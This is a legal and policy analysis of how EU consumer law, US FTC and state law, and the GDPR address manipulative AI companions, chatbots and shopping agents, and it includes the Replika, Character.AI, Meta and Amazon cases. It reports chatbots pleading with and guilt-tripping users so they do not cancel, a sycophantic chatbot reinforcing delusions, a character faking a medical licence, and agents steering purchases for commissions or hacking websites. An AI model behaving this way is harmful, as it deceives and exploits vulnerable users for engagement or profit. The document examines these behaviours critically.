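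The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a technology policy think tank, rejects the whole category. It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission cited no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that a test based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use might apply equally to books and television. The last criticism is fair, because people disagree about how much use is excessive. The lack of a diagnosis matters less, since a feature can keep people online longer than they intended without making them ill. Uncertain evidence is also a stronger argument against banning a feature than against requiring a switch that leaves it in place.

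Campaigners think the switch is too weak. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had called for features that encourage people to spend time or money to be off by default. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered requiring this for everyone but rejected it, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the likely result to cookie banners, which companies made so hard to navigate that frustrated users blamed the law.

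The Commission's consultation offers some support for turning addictive features off by default. Of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that consumers opt in to such features. This is weak evidence of what the public wants, because it leaves out everyone who opposed action. The TikTok case is stronger evidence, because the Commission objected that users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools, and an off switch might fail for the same reason. People who depend on an AI companion are probably among the least likely to switch off the behaviour that keeps them using it.

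Domínguez de Olazábal also asks whether a feature with an off switch could still be unlawful under Article 10. That should be possible, because otherwise a company could use Article 17 to defend a manipulative design by pointing to a setting that few people use. The legislators could settle this by stating that compliance with Article 17 is no defence to a breach of Article 10.

The Commission proposed a stricter rule for children in the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. The Act, which is also not yet law, would require providers of AI companions accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, notes that the duty would extend to general conversational chatbots. It would apply without a child having to find the right setting. But Roeingh asks how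 a provider can test for a harm that may emerge only over time, and how to distinguish engagement from dependency.

### Agents that buy for their users

Article 26 would apply to companies that offer consumers an "automated system", meaning software that can make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. It would cover a retailer's own shopping agent as well as an independent one, but not financial services. An assistant that recommends a vacuum cleaner but leaves the purchase to the user would probably fall outside this definition and remain subject to the general rules.

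Consumers would choose, when they first use an agent, whether to confirm every contract, only some or none. They might let it buy anything under €50 without asking. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, focuses on an exception in Article 26(4)(b). If the agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the consumer has chosen not to confirm any contracts.

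This would fill a gap in laws that require a distorted decision, since an agent that chooses on the user's behalf may not distort any decision the user makes. Under Article 26(4)(b), an authority would have to prove only the payment or conflict and the missing disclosure or confirmation, not that the agent chose badly or that the user would have chosen better.

Legal 500 describes the rule as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification. An agent funded by subscriptions could buy on its own, while one funded by commissions would have to ask the user each time a conflict of interest arose. That gives companies a reason to offer agents without conflicts. If most agents earned commissions, though, users might approve repeated disclosures without reading them. They would see the offer the agent had chosen but might not know about a cheaper one it had passed over.

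### Fines and enforcement by the Commission

Article 30(4) of the DFA would let the European Commission, as well as national authorities and courts, investigate and act against some infringements that affect much of the EU. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this new power is the more important reason for replacing the directive, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. The power also depends on a separate proposal to revise the rules on cooperation between consumer authorities.

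Under Article 35(6), the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In coordinated national cases, the maximum fine would still have to be at least 4% of turnover in the member states concerned. For a company that earns most of its revenue outside Europe, the change from European to worldwide turnover would raise the maximum fine more than the increase from 4% to 6%.

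Central enforcement could help with chatbots, because one authority could demand a company's records and test results for the whole EU. It would not help much with a companion app popular in only two countries, which national authorities would probably still handle. The higher fine would not make it easier to find out what a chatbot had told its users in private.

### Whether existing law is already enough

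According to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies told the Commission's consultation that existing EU law deals with these harms. The think tank accepts that this argument is superficially appealing, since the DSA already bans manipulative interfaces and the UCPD misleading practices. It also acknowledges that laws that are reasonable individually can work badly together.

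The companies are right that existing law already prohibits many dark patterns. The Commission's own review of consumer law concluded that the law's principles remained sound, and Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that existing law often prohibits deceptive design. But unless a practice is on the blacklist, an authority has to prove unfairness again for each new design, and this case-by-case enforcement has not stopped such designs from spreading. A list of flat bans would save authorities much of that work, even where the banned practices were already illegal.

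The argument is weaker for AI products. Article 25 of the DSA does not cover most AI companions, and the current consumer directive does not generally require a shopping agent to stop for confirmation when its provider has a conflict of interest. Companies could reasonably reply that a few targeted amendments would close these gaps, and that a new regulation covering influencers, games and ticket sales goes much further.

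The Commission estimates that the DFA could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year. That figure includes the value of lost time, so it depends partly on how much of their time on these services people would rather have spent elsewhere. Companies have a stronger practical objection to the 12-month deadline, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers short for redesigning interfaces across the whole consumer internet. Retraining a chatbot's model and checking that it no longer produces pleas to users is harder than removing a countdown timer, and a provider might need the 12 months to do it.

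## US consumer protection law: deception, unfairness and the new state statutes

US federal cases against manipulative design rest mainly on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC applies separate tests for deception and unfairness. False statements by a chatbot can count as deception, but if the chatbot pressures users with true statements, the FTC has to prove unfairness, which is harder. State attorneys general enforce similar state statutes and have brought the most prominent cases against chatbot companies.

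### Statements that mislead

A practice is deceptive if a company's statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that a customer lost money. If a product targets a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. Dickinson compares this test with the EU's rule on misleading practices, and the two would usually lead to the same result.

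It is deceptive for an AI companion to tell a user that she must wait until the end of the month to cancel when she could do so at once, and the company could not easily blame the software. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot invented a retroactive discount for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline liable. The ruling does not bind American courts, but the airline's argument would be no stronger against the FTC, because deception requires no intent.

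An AI assistant that earns a commission on the vacuum cleaners it recommends can mislead users by not disclosing the commission. FTC guidelines require influencers to disclose a material connection with a brand, such as payment, so that buyers can decide how much weight to give the recommendation. The same reasoning applies to software that people consult as a neutral adviser.

An AI companion's pleas are as hard to call deceptive under US law as under the EU's rule on misleading practices. The FTC would have to show that a reasonable user takes "I'll be lonely without you" literally and that it affects her decision. It might be able to show this for a product aimed at children. But a companion can also use statements that the user knows are accurate, such as "You told me in March that you have nobody else to talk to." This doesn't mislead her, though it may keep her subscribed more effectively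 than a lie would.

### Pressure without a lie

Congress wrote the unfairness test into the FTC Act in 1994. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The test does not require a false statement or intent, but it does require actual or likely injury, which the EU's rule on undue influence does not.

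If the companion charges a subscription, injury is the easiest element of unfairness to prove. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small loss to each of many people can be a substantial injury. One unwanted month at $15 might therefore be enough if the companion persuades a hundred thousand users to pay for it, whereas such losses would probably not count under the AI Act's ban. Under the same policy statement, emotional harm alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Someone who uses a free companion for longer than she wanted, and feels worse for it, therefore has a weak case unless her health suffers.

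The main difficulty is avoidability, because the company will point out that she could have ignored the message and cancelled. The FTC could answer with its 1980 statement, under which it acts when sellers unreasonably create or exploit an obstacle to consumers' free decisions. The statement also covers undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as cancer patients who are sold fraudulent cures. The FTC could argue that a companion creates such an obstacle when it spends a year building attachment and then uses that attachment against a user who wants to leave. A court might accept this argument if the companion reminds a widow of her husband, but it would be more reluctant if a customer felt guilty for a minute.

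The last element depends on which practice the FTC weighs. Many people enjoy a companion's warmth, so a case against emotional language in general would probably fail. It is much harder to name a benefit of messages that begin only after a user asks to cancel.

The FTC has used its unfairness authority against interface design before. In 2022 Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million after the agency accused it of using confusing button layouts in Fortnite to charge players for things they had not meant to buy. Unlike those players, a user who reads an AI companion's plea and decides to keep paying has agreed to the charge, and no FTC case seems to have established that emotional pressure alone makes such a charge unfair.

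### The Amazon Prime settlement

The FTC's remedies are also limited. It generally cannot seek a fine for a first breach of section 5, and since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling it can no longer go straight to federal court for refunds over such breaches. To get money quickly, it needs a more specific rule or statute, such as the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which covers online subscriptions that renew until the customer cancels. ROSCA requires sellers to disclose the material terms before they take billing details, obtain express informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

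ROSCA was central to the FTC's largest money judgment on manipulative design. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds over its Prime subscription. The FTC had accused Amazon of using confusing interfaces to enrol people without their consent and of deliberately making cancellation difficult. In internal documents, an employee remarked that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world". The complaint called the designs dark patterns that, in JURIST's summary (*FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B*), exploited cognitive biases.

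No court ruled on most of that. A week before the settlement, the judge found that Amazon had broken ROSCA, but MediaPost's *Amazon Settles 'Dark Patterns' Charges For $2.5 Billion* explains that the ruling concerned the duty to disclose terms before collecting billing information. That issue turned on what appeared on the screen and when, so the judge did not need to decide whether anyone's judgment had been impaired. Amazon settled two days into the trial and neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

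The refunds were for an estimated 35 million people, an average of about $43 each. The FTC could add these small losses together and never had to show that any one of them was serious.

The order, which binds only Amazon, also requires the company to give customers a clear button for declining Prime and bars it from labelling that button "No, I don't want Free Shipping". That label resembles the companion's guilt trip in a milder form, since it makes customers reject something attractive in order to decline.

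For an AI companion with a paid subscription, ROSCA may be more useful than the unfairness test. If a user can cancel only by telling the companion, and it keeps asking her to reconsider, the FTC could argue that the company does not offer a simple way to stop the charges. It would not have to prove that these requests overcame her judgment. The company could defeat this claim by adding an ordinary cancellation button, even if the companion still urged every user who mentioned leaving to stay.

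### The FTC and AI companions

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and what they do to limit harm to children. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, so they did not accuse anyone of a breach. As of early December 2026 the agency does not appear to have published any findings.

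Luka, the company behind Replika, was not on the list, although the FTC had already received a complaint about it. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that three organisations filed the complaint in January 2025, accusing Luka of faking testimonials and using manipulative prompts to sell upgrades to vulnerable users. The testimonials would make a straightforward deception case, but the prompts raise the harder question of whether the timing of an honest offer can be unfair. The FTC does not have to act on such complaints, and it has not publicly announced a case against Luka.

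The FTC's completed AI cases are mostly about false advertising. In August 2026 the agency finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 for falsely claiming to offer an AI marketing service based on "active listening" (FTC, 2026). It has also opened a broader investigation, which a spokesperson confirmed on 30 September without giving details, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The news came after AI companies had disclosed that their agents had hacked outside websites. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes the investigation's subject as the safety of AI systems, which may or may not include manipulation.

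A policy statement that the FTC proposed on 1 July 2026 could reach further. According to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), the agency would regard it as likely deception for a developer to steer a model towards objectives that users do not expect. It reasons that people who buy a helpful assistant expect accurate answers, so undisclosed steering misleads them. The proposal's immediate aim is to warn companies against altering outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states, as Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports. But the same reasoning applies to the assistant that steers buyers towards a commission, and perhaps to a companion that its maker has secretly tuned to keep people subscribed. Both companies could avoid liability by clearly disclosing the steering, and could then continue it.

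### The states' settlement with Meta

In August 2026, Meta agreed to the largest settlement yet over manipulative design, surpassing the Amazon judgment. It settled with nearly all the states in the second week of a trial in California, over features that they said had harmed young users of Facebook and Instagram. The headline figure is $17 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). But Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, points out that Meta will pay less than $13 billion, over ten years, unless Google and TikTok adopt similar measures and contribute too.

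The states accused Meta of deceiving the public about the risks, of collecting children's data without parental consent, and of unfairly using features that "induce compulsive use" in minors. The last claim comes closest to addressing manipulation that involves no lie. According to Fortune (2026), it covered features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay and push notifications, which the states believed Meta had engineered to exploit adolescents' vulnerabilities. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that the states relied heavily on Meta's internal research.

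Because Meta settled, the trial ended without a verdict on whether inducing compulsive use is unfair. The states still obtained design changes that an order against false advertising would not normally include. Teenagers will have a two-hour daily limit across both platforms and, by default, no access between midnight and 6 a.m. A similar settlement with an AI companion company could limit the length of conversations or ban messages to children who have stopped replying.

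### The states' cases against chatbot companies

Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot on 8 January 2026, when its attorney general sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI. Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) quotes his claim that the product exploits children's "inability to distinguish between real and artificial 'friends.'" He asked the court to prohibit further deceptive or unfair practices. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot* reports that the suit also alleges unfair exploitation of children's data under a state privacy law that had taken effect eight days earlier.

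In May, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI on the narrower theory that its characters posed as licensed medical professionals, and asked for a preliminary injunction. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one character told an investigator it had attended medical school in London and could practise in Pennsylvania, and gave a fake licence number. The state relies on its rules about practising medicine, so it does not have to show that the character changed anyone's decision or harmed anyone. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) identifies products that imitate licensed professionals as one of the states' clearest priorities. These products are also among the easiest targets, because an investigator can check a licence number in minutes.

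The cases against OpenAI are more ambitious. Florida sued in June 2026. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state later asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails set by third parties. On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts.

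According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of reporting by Platformer, the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it. They say the company then abused that trust when the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI replied that it has built industry-leading protections for younger users and that no system can be perfect.

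The unfairness theory describes manipulation quite well, since an agreeable chatbot can gain influence over a user before it says anything false. But the attorneys general have framed much of their case as deception. The Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* concerns what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT's safety. If the states can prove that OpenAI knew of the dangers and advertised the product as safe, they may not need to prove that agreeableness is itself unfair. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) similarly describes claims about harm to children and the deception of adults.

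The states may have less to gain from Character.AI. Its maker filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits. States can still seek an order to protect the public, but they must generally collect any money through the bankruptcy, alongside other creditors.

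Forty attorneys general filed a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy case on 14 October. An investigation by several states had found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The notice only reserves the states' right to object to a sale and is not a lawsuit, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) points out. The states worry that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary safeguards, including its 2025 decision to end open-ended chats for users under 18. By November, 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of users' data, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

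### Statutes written for AI

California, New York and Texas have passed laws that avoid the uncertainties of unfairness, though none of them bans manipulation as such.

| Law | In force since | What the plaintiff must prove | Who can sue | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | A missing notice or safeguard, and an injury that resulted from it | Anyone the breach injured | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
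| New York's AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | A missing notice or self-harm protocol | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | 1 January 2026 | That the system's developer or deployer intentionally aimed to encourage self-harm, violence or crime | Attorney general | Up to $200,000 per violation |

SB 243 applies to companion chatbots. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must state clearly that it is AI. The operator also needs a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. New York requires a similar protocol, and operators there must also give notices to adults, at the start of a conversation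 and every three hours while it continues.

A plaintiff under these laws does not have to show that a chatbot distorted anyone's decision. In California she must still show that the breach caused her injury, which may be difficult if all she can prove is a missing reminder. The $1,000 minimum matters most for people whose losses are small or hard to value, since they would otherwise have little reason to sue.

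Both laws allow a companion chatbot to plead with its users if it displays every required notice and follows its self-harm protocol. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed that duty. According to Mills, the version of a later California bill, SB 300, that cleared an Assembly committee in August 2026 included measures against manipulative engagement techniques and emotional dependence.

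An earlier Texas bill borrowed the EU's language about manipulative techniques and materially distorted behaviour, but the law the state adopted is narrower. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to incite or encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime. Because the law requires intent, it probably does not apply if an AI companion learned in training to agree with suicidal users and nobody at the company wanted this. The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to correct a breach before suing.

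The same facts might still breach Texas's older consumer protection statute, so a company that complies with the new AI law could be liable under the old one. The state's attorney general relied on that kind of law in August 2025 when he opened an investigation into whether Character.AI and Meta had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools.

### Lawsuits by users and families

State consumer statutes that let individuals sue often require a financial loss, so they fit poorly when the harm is a death or a breakdown. Families have therefore relied heavily on product liability and negligence, arguing that the chatbot was a defective product or that the company failed to take reasonable care.

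The best-known case followed the 2024 death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who had become attached to a Character.AI character. His mother claimed that the chatbot drew him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle her case and others on undisclosed terms. Mills counts five, all brought by families who said chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides. Dozens of private suits against OpenAI are still pending.

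These claims don't require a lie or a transactional decision, and one successful claim can be worth more than a thousand small refunds. But they do require serious harm and proof that the chatbot helped to cause it, so they offer no remedy to someone who merely kept paying for a companion she wanted to leave.

### Free speech and platform immunity

Companies can also argue that the First Amendment protects what their chatbots write. This defence is weak against most deception claims, because the amendment does not protect false or misleading commercial speech. Truthful emotional appeals have much better protection, so a company that used only true statements to keep its customers could raise a constitutional defence as well as argue that its conduct does not meet the three elements of unfairness.

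In the Setzer case, Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, and let most of the claims proceed. The trial court's ruling was preliminary, and the case settled before an appeals court could review it.

Techdirt's article on the proposed FTC policy takes the opposite view. It relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, in which the Supreme Court gave video games full First Amendment protection, and on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Court treated a platform's choices about what to display as editorial judgment. The article argues that "steering" a model is likewise editing. The analogy is strong for a chatbot openly designed to express a viewpoint, such as the Catholic chatbot the article mentions,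 but weaker for a companion chatbot that learned to plead with users because pleading kept them online. The Court in *Moody* expressly left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and it is hard to say what message a company expresses through a tactic that nobody there chose.

The new state laws are probably more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than an order against emotional language, because courts are more tolerant of duties to disclose plain facts. Settlements avoid that question. Calvert reports the criticism that some of the changes Meta accepted would be struck down if a statute imposed them.

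The other defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which an online service is not liable as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It has limited claims about design: in October 2024 the judge in the Meta case ruled that it barred some of the states' unfairness claims, but allowed the deception claims to go ahead. A chatbot company has a weaker defence than Meta because its own model generates the replies. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 in its first attempt to have the Setzer case dismissed. It might have had a partial argument, because users create many of its characters, but users do not write the characters' replies. No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers chatbot output.

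Both defences are strongest, and consumer law weakest, when a chatbot shifts political views. The FTC can act only against practices in or affecting commerce, and political speech has the fullest constitutional protection. A state could still pursue a false claim that a chatbot is neutral, as under EU consumer law. According to Techdirt, the FTC declined in 2004 to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because its chairman thought the First Amendment left it to the American people to judge news content.

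## Data protection law: controlling the personal data behind the influence

The GDPR has no rule against manipulation as such, so a manipulative chatbot breaches it only through its use of personal data. Unlike consumer law, the GDPR also applies to political campaigns that sell nothing.

Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, including what a logged-in user types to a chatbot and what the chatbot infers about her. The main duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The controller must be able to show that it complies, which helps authorities investigate private conversations.

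### Legal basis and consent

A controller needs one of six legal bases for every use of personal data. The three most relevant to chatbots are the user's consent, necessity for a contract with them, and the controller's legitimate interests.

Suppose a widow signs up for an AI companion that promises to remember her, and tells it about her late husband. The contract probably covers storing what she says, but probably not analysing her messages to predict when she will cancel and which memory would make her stay. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, which began as a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a contract can justify processing personal data only if the processing is objectively indispensable to the service, and the companion can talk to her without making these predictions.

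The company would then have to rely on her consent or on its legitimate interests. To rely on legitimate interests, it must have a lawful interest, such as keeping customers, and must need the data to pursue it. The user's interests must not outweigh the company's, and weighing them includes considering what she could reasonably expect. She might expect a reminder after a month away from the app, but she would hardly expect the company to search her conversations for the most painful thing to mention. If none of the six legal bases covers what the company did with her data, it is in breach even if the resulting message had no effect on her.

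Valid consent is free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the user must be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it. These conditions directly address manipulation, but only of her choice about data. If a companion replies "Don't you trust me?" whenever she refuses to share her messages with advertisers, any consent it obtains that way is not free. Consent also covers only the purpose she gave it for, so letting the companion remember her conversations doesn't allow the company to use them to time its sales offers. But a company that asks plainly and accepts a refusal can get valid consent from many users, including lonely ones.

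### Fairness and purpose limitation

Fairness is the closest the GDPR comes to a general rule on manipulation. Article 5 requires controllers to process data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner", but the regulation doesn't define fairness. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, has partly defined it in its guidelines on data protection by design, under which controllers should not deceive people about what they do with data or exploit their needs or vulnerabilities. An AI companion would breach this standard if it identified its loneliest users from their messages and pleaded harder with them to stay. An authority would not have to show that any of them stayed longer.

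The guidelines aren't binding, and no authority appears to have used fairness in this way against a chatbot. A 2021 EDPB decision offers some support for doing so. The EDPB treated transparency as a principle broader than the specific duties that implement it, so a serious failure can breach both the principle and the duties. The same reasoning should apply to fairness, so a company could use personal data unfairly even if it had a legal basis and a complete privacy policy.

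Purpose limitation is more concrete. A company must specify its purposes when it collects personal data, and may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. A user who tells an AI companion about a bereavement is looking for comfort, and using her grief to sell her an upgrade is hard to reconcile with that. A company might try to avoid the problem by declaring a broad purpose such as "improving users' experience", but the EU's data protection authorities said in 2013 that such wording is usually too vague.

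### Health, political views and inferences

Article 9 prohibits using data about health or sexual orientation, or data revealing political opinions or religious beliefs, unless an exception applies. The most relevant exception is explicit consent. Article 9 can apply even if the user never states the sensitive fact herself. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of a person's partner could reveal that person's sexual orientation, and in 2024 it treated an online order for pharmacy-only medicines as health data.

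A companion chatbot that infers depression from late-night messages and uses the inference to choose its appeals needs the user's explicit consent, because depression is health data. Loneliness alone probably isn't. The consent requirement is harder for a political chatbot to avoid, because it has to infer a voter's political views to tailor its arguments to her. Parties and other non-profit bodies with political aims have an exception for their members and people in regular contact with them, but it doesn't cover strangers who use a chatbot.

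Replika's maker, Luka, told the Italian data protection authority in 2023 that users gave explicit consent by spontaneously sharing sensitive information. This argument is weak because someone who tells a chatbot that she is depressed has disclosed information about her health but has not agreed to any particular use of it.

Article 9 treats manipulative and helpful uses alike. An assistant uses health data whether it plays up a buyer's allergies to sell her a vacuum cleaner or takes them into account to give her honest advice. Both uses need an exception, and valid explicit consent from her may provide one for both. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would separately restrict advertising based on such data.

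### Objecting to profiling, and automated decisions

Users can object to profiling. If the profiling is for direct marketing, the company must stop when a user objects, whatever her reasons. Prompts to buy the premium version of an AI companion are probably direct marketing, but it is less clear whether a plea to stay in a conversation is.

For other profiling that rests on legitimate interests, she has to give reasons relating to her own situation, and the company may continue if it has compelling grounds. The company breaches this rule only if its chatbot keeps using her profile after an objection the company had to respect. The right is therefore of little use to someone who doesn't know that the company has profiled her, or who is too attached to the companion to object.

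Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It does not usually cover persuasion, because the user makes the decision herself. Regulators' guidance allows for exceptions, such as repeatedly targeting someone in financial difficulty with advertisements for expensive loans. Article 22 would more clearly apply to a chatbot that refused a customer credit without human involvement.

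Article 22 of the GDPR might apply to a shopping agent because the agent can conclude contracts, which have legal effects. But the article allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly agreed to. In those cases, the company must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A company that offers neither could be in breach, but even if it offers both, its agent could still favour sellers who pay commission.

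### Design and risk assessment

Article 25 requires controllers to build the data protection principles, including fairness, into a product from the start. Article 35 requires them to assess the impact of processing in advance if it is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. An AI companion that stores intimate conversations with vulnerable people would almost certainly need such an assessment.

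A company would breach these duties if it launched the companion without considering whether its memory could be used to exploit grieving users, or if it identified the danger and did nothing. An authority could prove either breach from the company's records, without finding a user who had changed her mind. The duties are less useful against a company that assessed the risk carefully but reached the wrong conclusion.

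### What an order, a fine and compensation each require

An authority does not need to prove harm to find a breach of the GDPR. It can order a company to stop using data unlawfully even if the company was not at fault. For example, it could forbid the company to use old conversations to dissuade users from cancelling.

The Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21) in December 2023 that a GDPR fine requires intent or negligence. Berlin's data protection authority had fined a property company about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' data longer than necessary. The Court ruled that an authority can fine a company without identifying a responsible manager. A company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it knew it was infringing the GDPR.

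The fault concerns the breach of data protection law, so an authority doesn't have to show that anyone meant to manipulate users. If an AI companion learns during training to exploit sensitive disclosures, the company may be negligent because it fed those disclosures into the system without a legal basis, even if nobody expected the tactic. Fines for breaching the principles, legal bases or users' rights can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaching the design and assessment duties is half that.

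Whether a fine stands can depend on how the regulator assessed fault. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon over targeted advertising. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

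Claimants can get compensation only if the breach caused them damage. In the leading case, *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21), the Austrian postal service had used an algorithm to infer people's party preferences, and a man who felt insulted by his result claimed €1,000. In May 2023 the Court of Justice held that he had to prove actual damage, but that non-financial damage does not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. In 2025 it confirmed that negative feelings such as fear or annoyance can count as damage if the claimant proves them.

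A user who is distressed to learn that a company exploited her grief could therefore claim compensation, even though her distress falls far below the AI Act's threshold of significant harm. Once she proves the breach and the damage, the company escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. The award may be small, because compensation under the GDPR isn't meant to punish the company. If she also wants her subscription fees back, she must show that the unlawful use of her data made her keep paying. Consumer organisations can combine such claims in a collective action where national law allows them to seek damages.

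### The Replika case

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, has come closest to applying the GDPR to a manipulative AI companion. It acted after journalists tested Replika and reported risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), an emergency order, required Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. Replika asked new users only for their name, email address and gender, and did not block those who said they were children.

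The order also addressed Replika's influence on its users. Luka advertised the companion as a way to improve mood, calm anxiety and find love. The Garante considered that features affecting a person's mood could increase the risks to vulnerable people. It did not examine how Replika affected users' moods or whether this served Luka's profits.

Luka blocked Replika in Italy. In June 2023 the Garante suspended the order on condition that Luka add age checks, improve its privacy policy and make it easier for users to exercise their rights. It also asked Luka for a plan to let users report inappropriate replies. None of the conditions concerned emotional pressure or attempts to keep people talking.

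The final decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), covers Luka's practices as they stood on 2 February 2023. Luka did not respond to the formal charges.

| Issue | Emergency order, 2023 | Final decision, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Provisional breach | Breach |
| Information for users | Provisional breach | Breach |
| Age checks and design | Provisional breach | Breach |
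| Children's consent | Provisional breach | Charge dropped |
| Sensitive data (Article 9) | Provisional breach | Not among the charges |
| Effects on mood | Mentioned as a risk | No finding |

Luka's privacy policy referred vaguely to contract, consent and legal authorisation without linking them to particular uses of data. It gave no legal basis for using data to develop the language model. The policy was available only in English, did not explain how long Luka kept data, and wrongly suggested that Replika made automated decisions about users.

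The failure to check ages breached the rule on data minimisation, because Luka collected data from children for a service it said was only for adults. The Garante dropped the charge about children's consent because Luka did not offer Replika to children, so it did not have to find a legal basis for processing their data. The Garante cited reports of self-harm linked to the chatbot as evidence of how serious the failings were, but did not find that Replika had caused any.

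The Garante found breaches of lawfulness and transparency under Article 5, but made no finding on manipulation and no separate finding on fairness, the principle that would fit manipulation best. Because its decision did not cover sensitive data, it also did not rule on Luka's argument that spontaneous disclosure is explicit consent.

In its press release *AI* of 19 May 2025, Garante Privacy announced a €5 million fine against Luka and a new investigation into how the company trained its model. It withheld its reasoning on the fine from the published decision and marked Luka's appeal as pending. The fine therefore gives other companies little guidance on how the Garante assessed fault.

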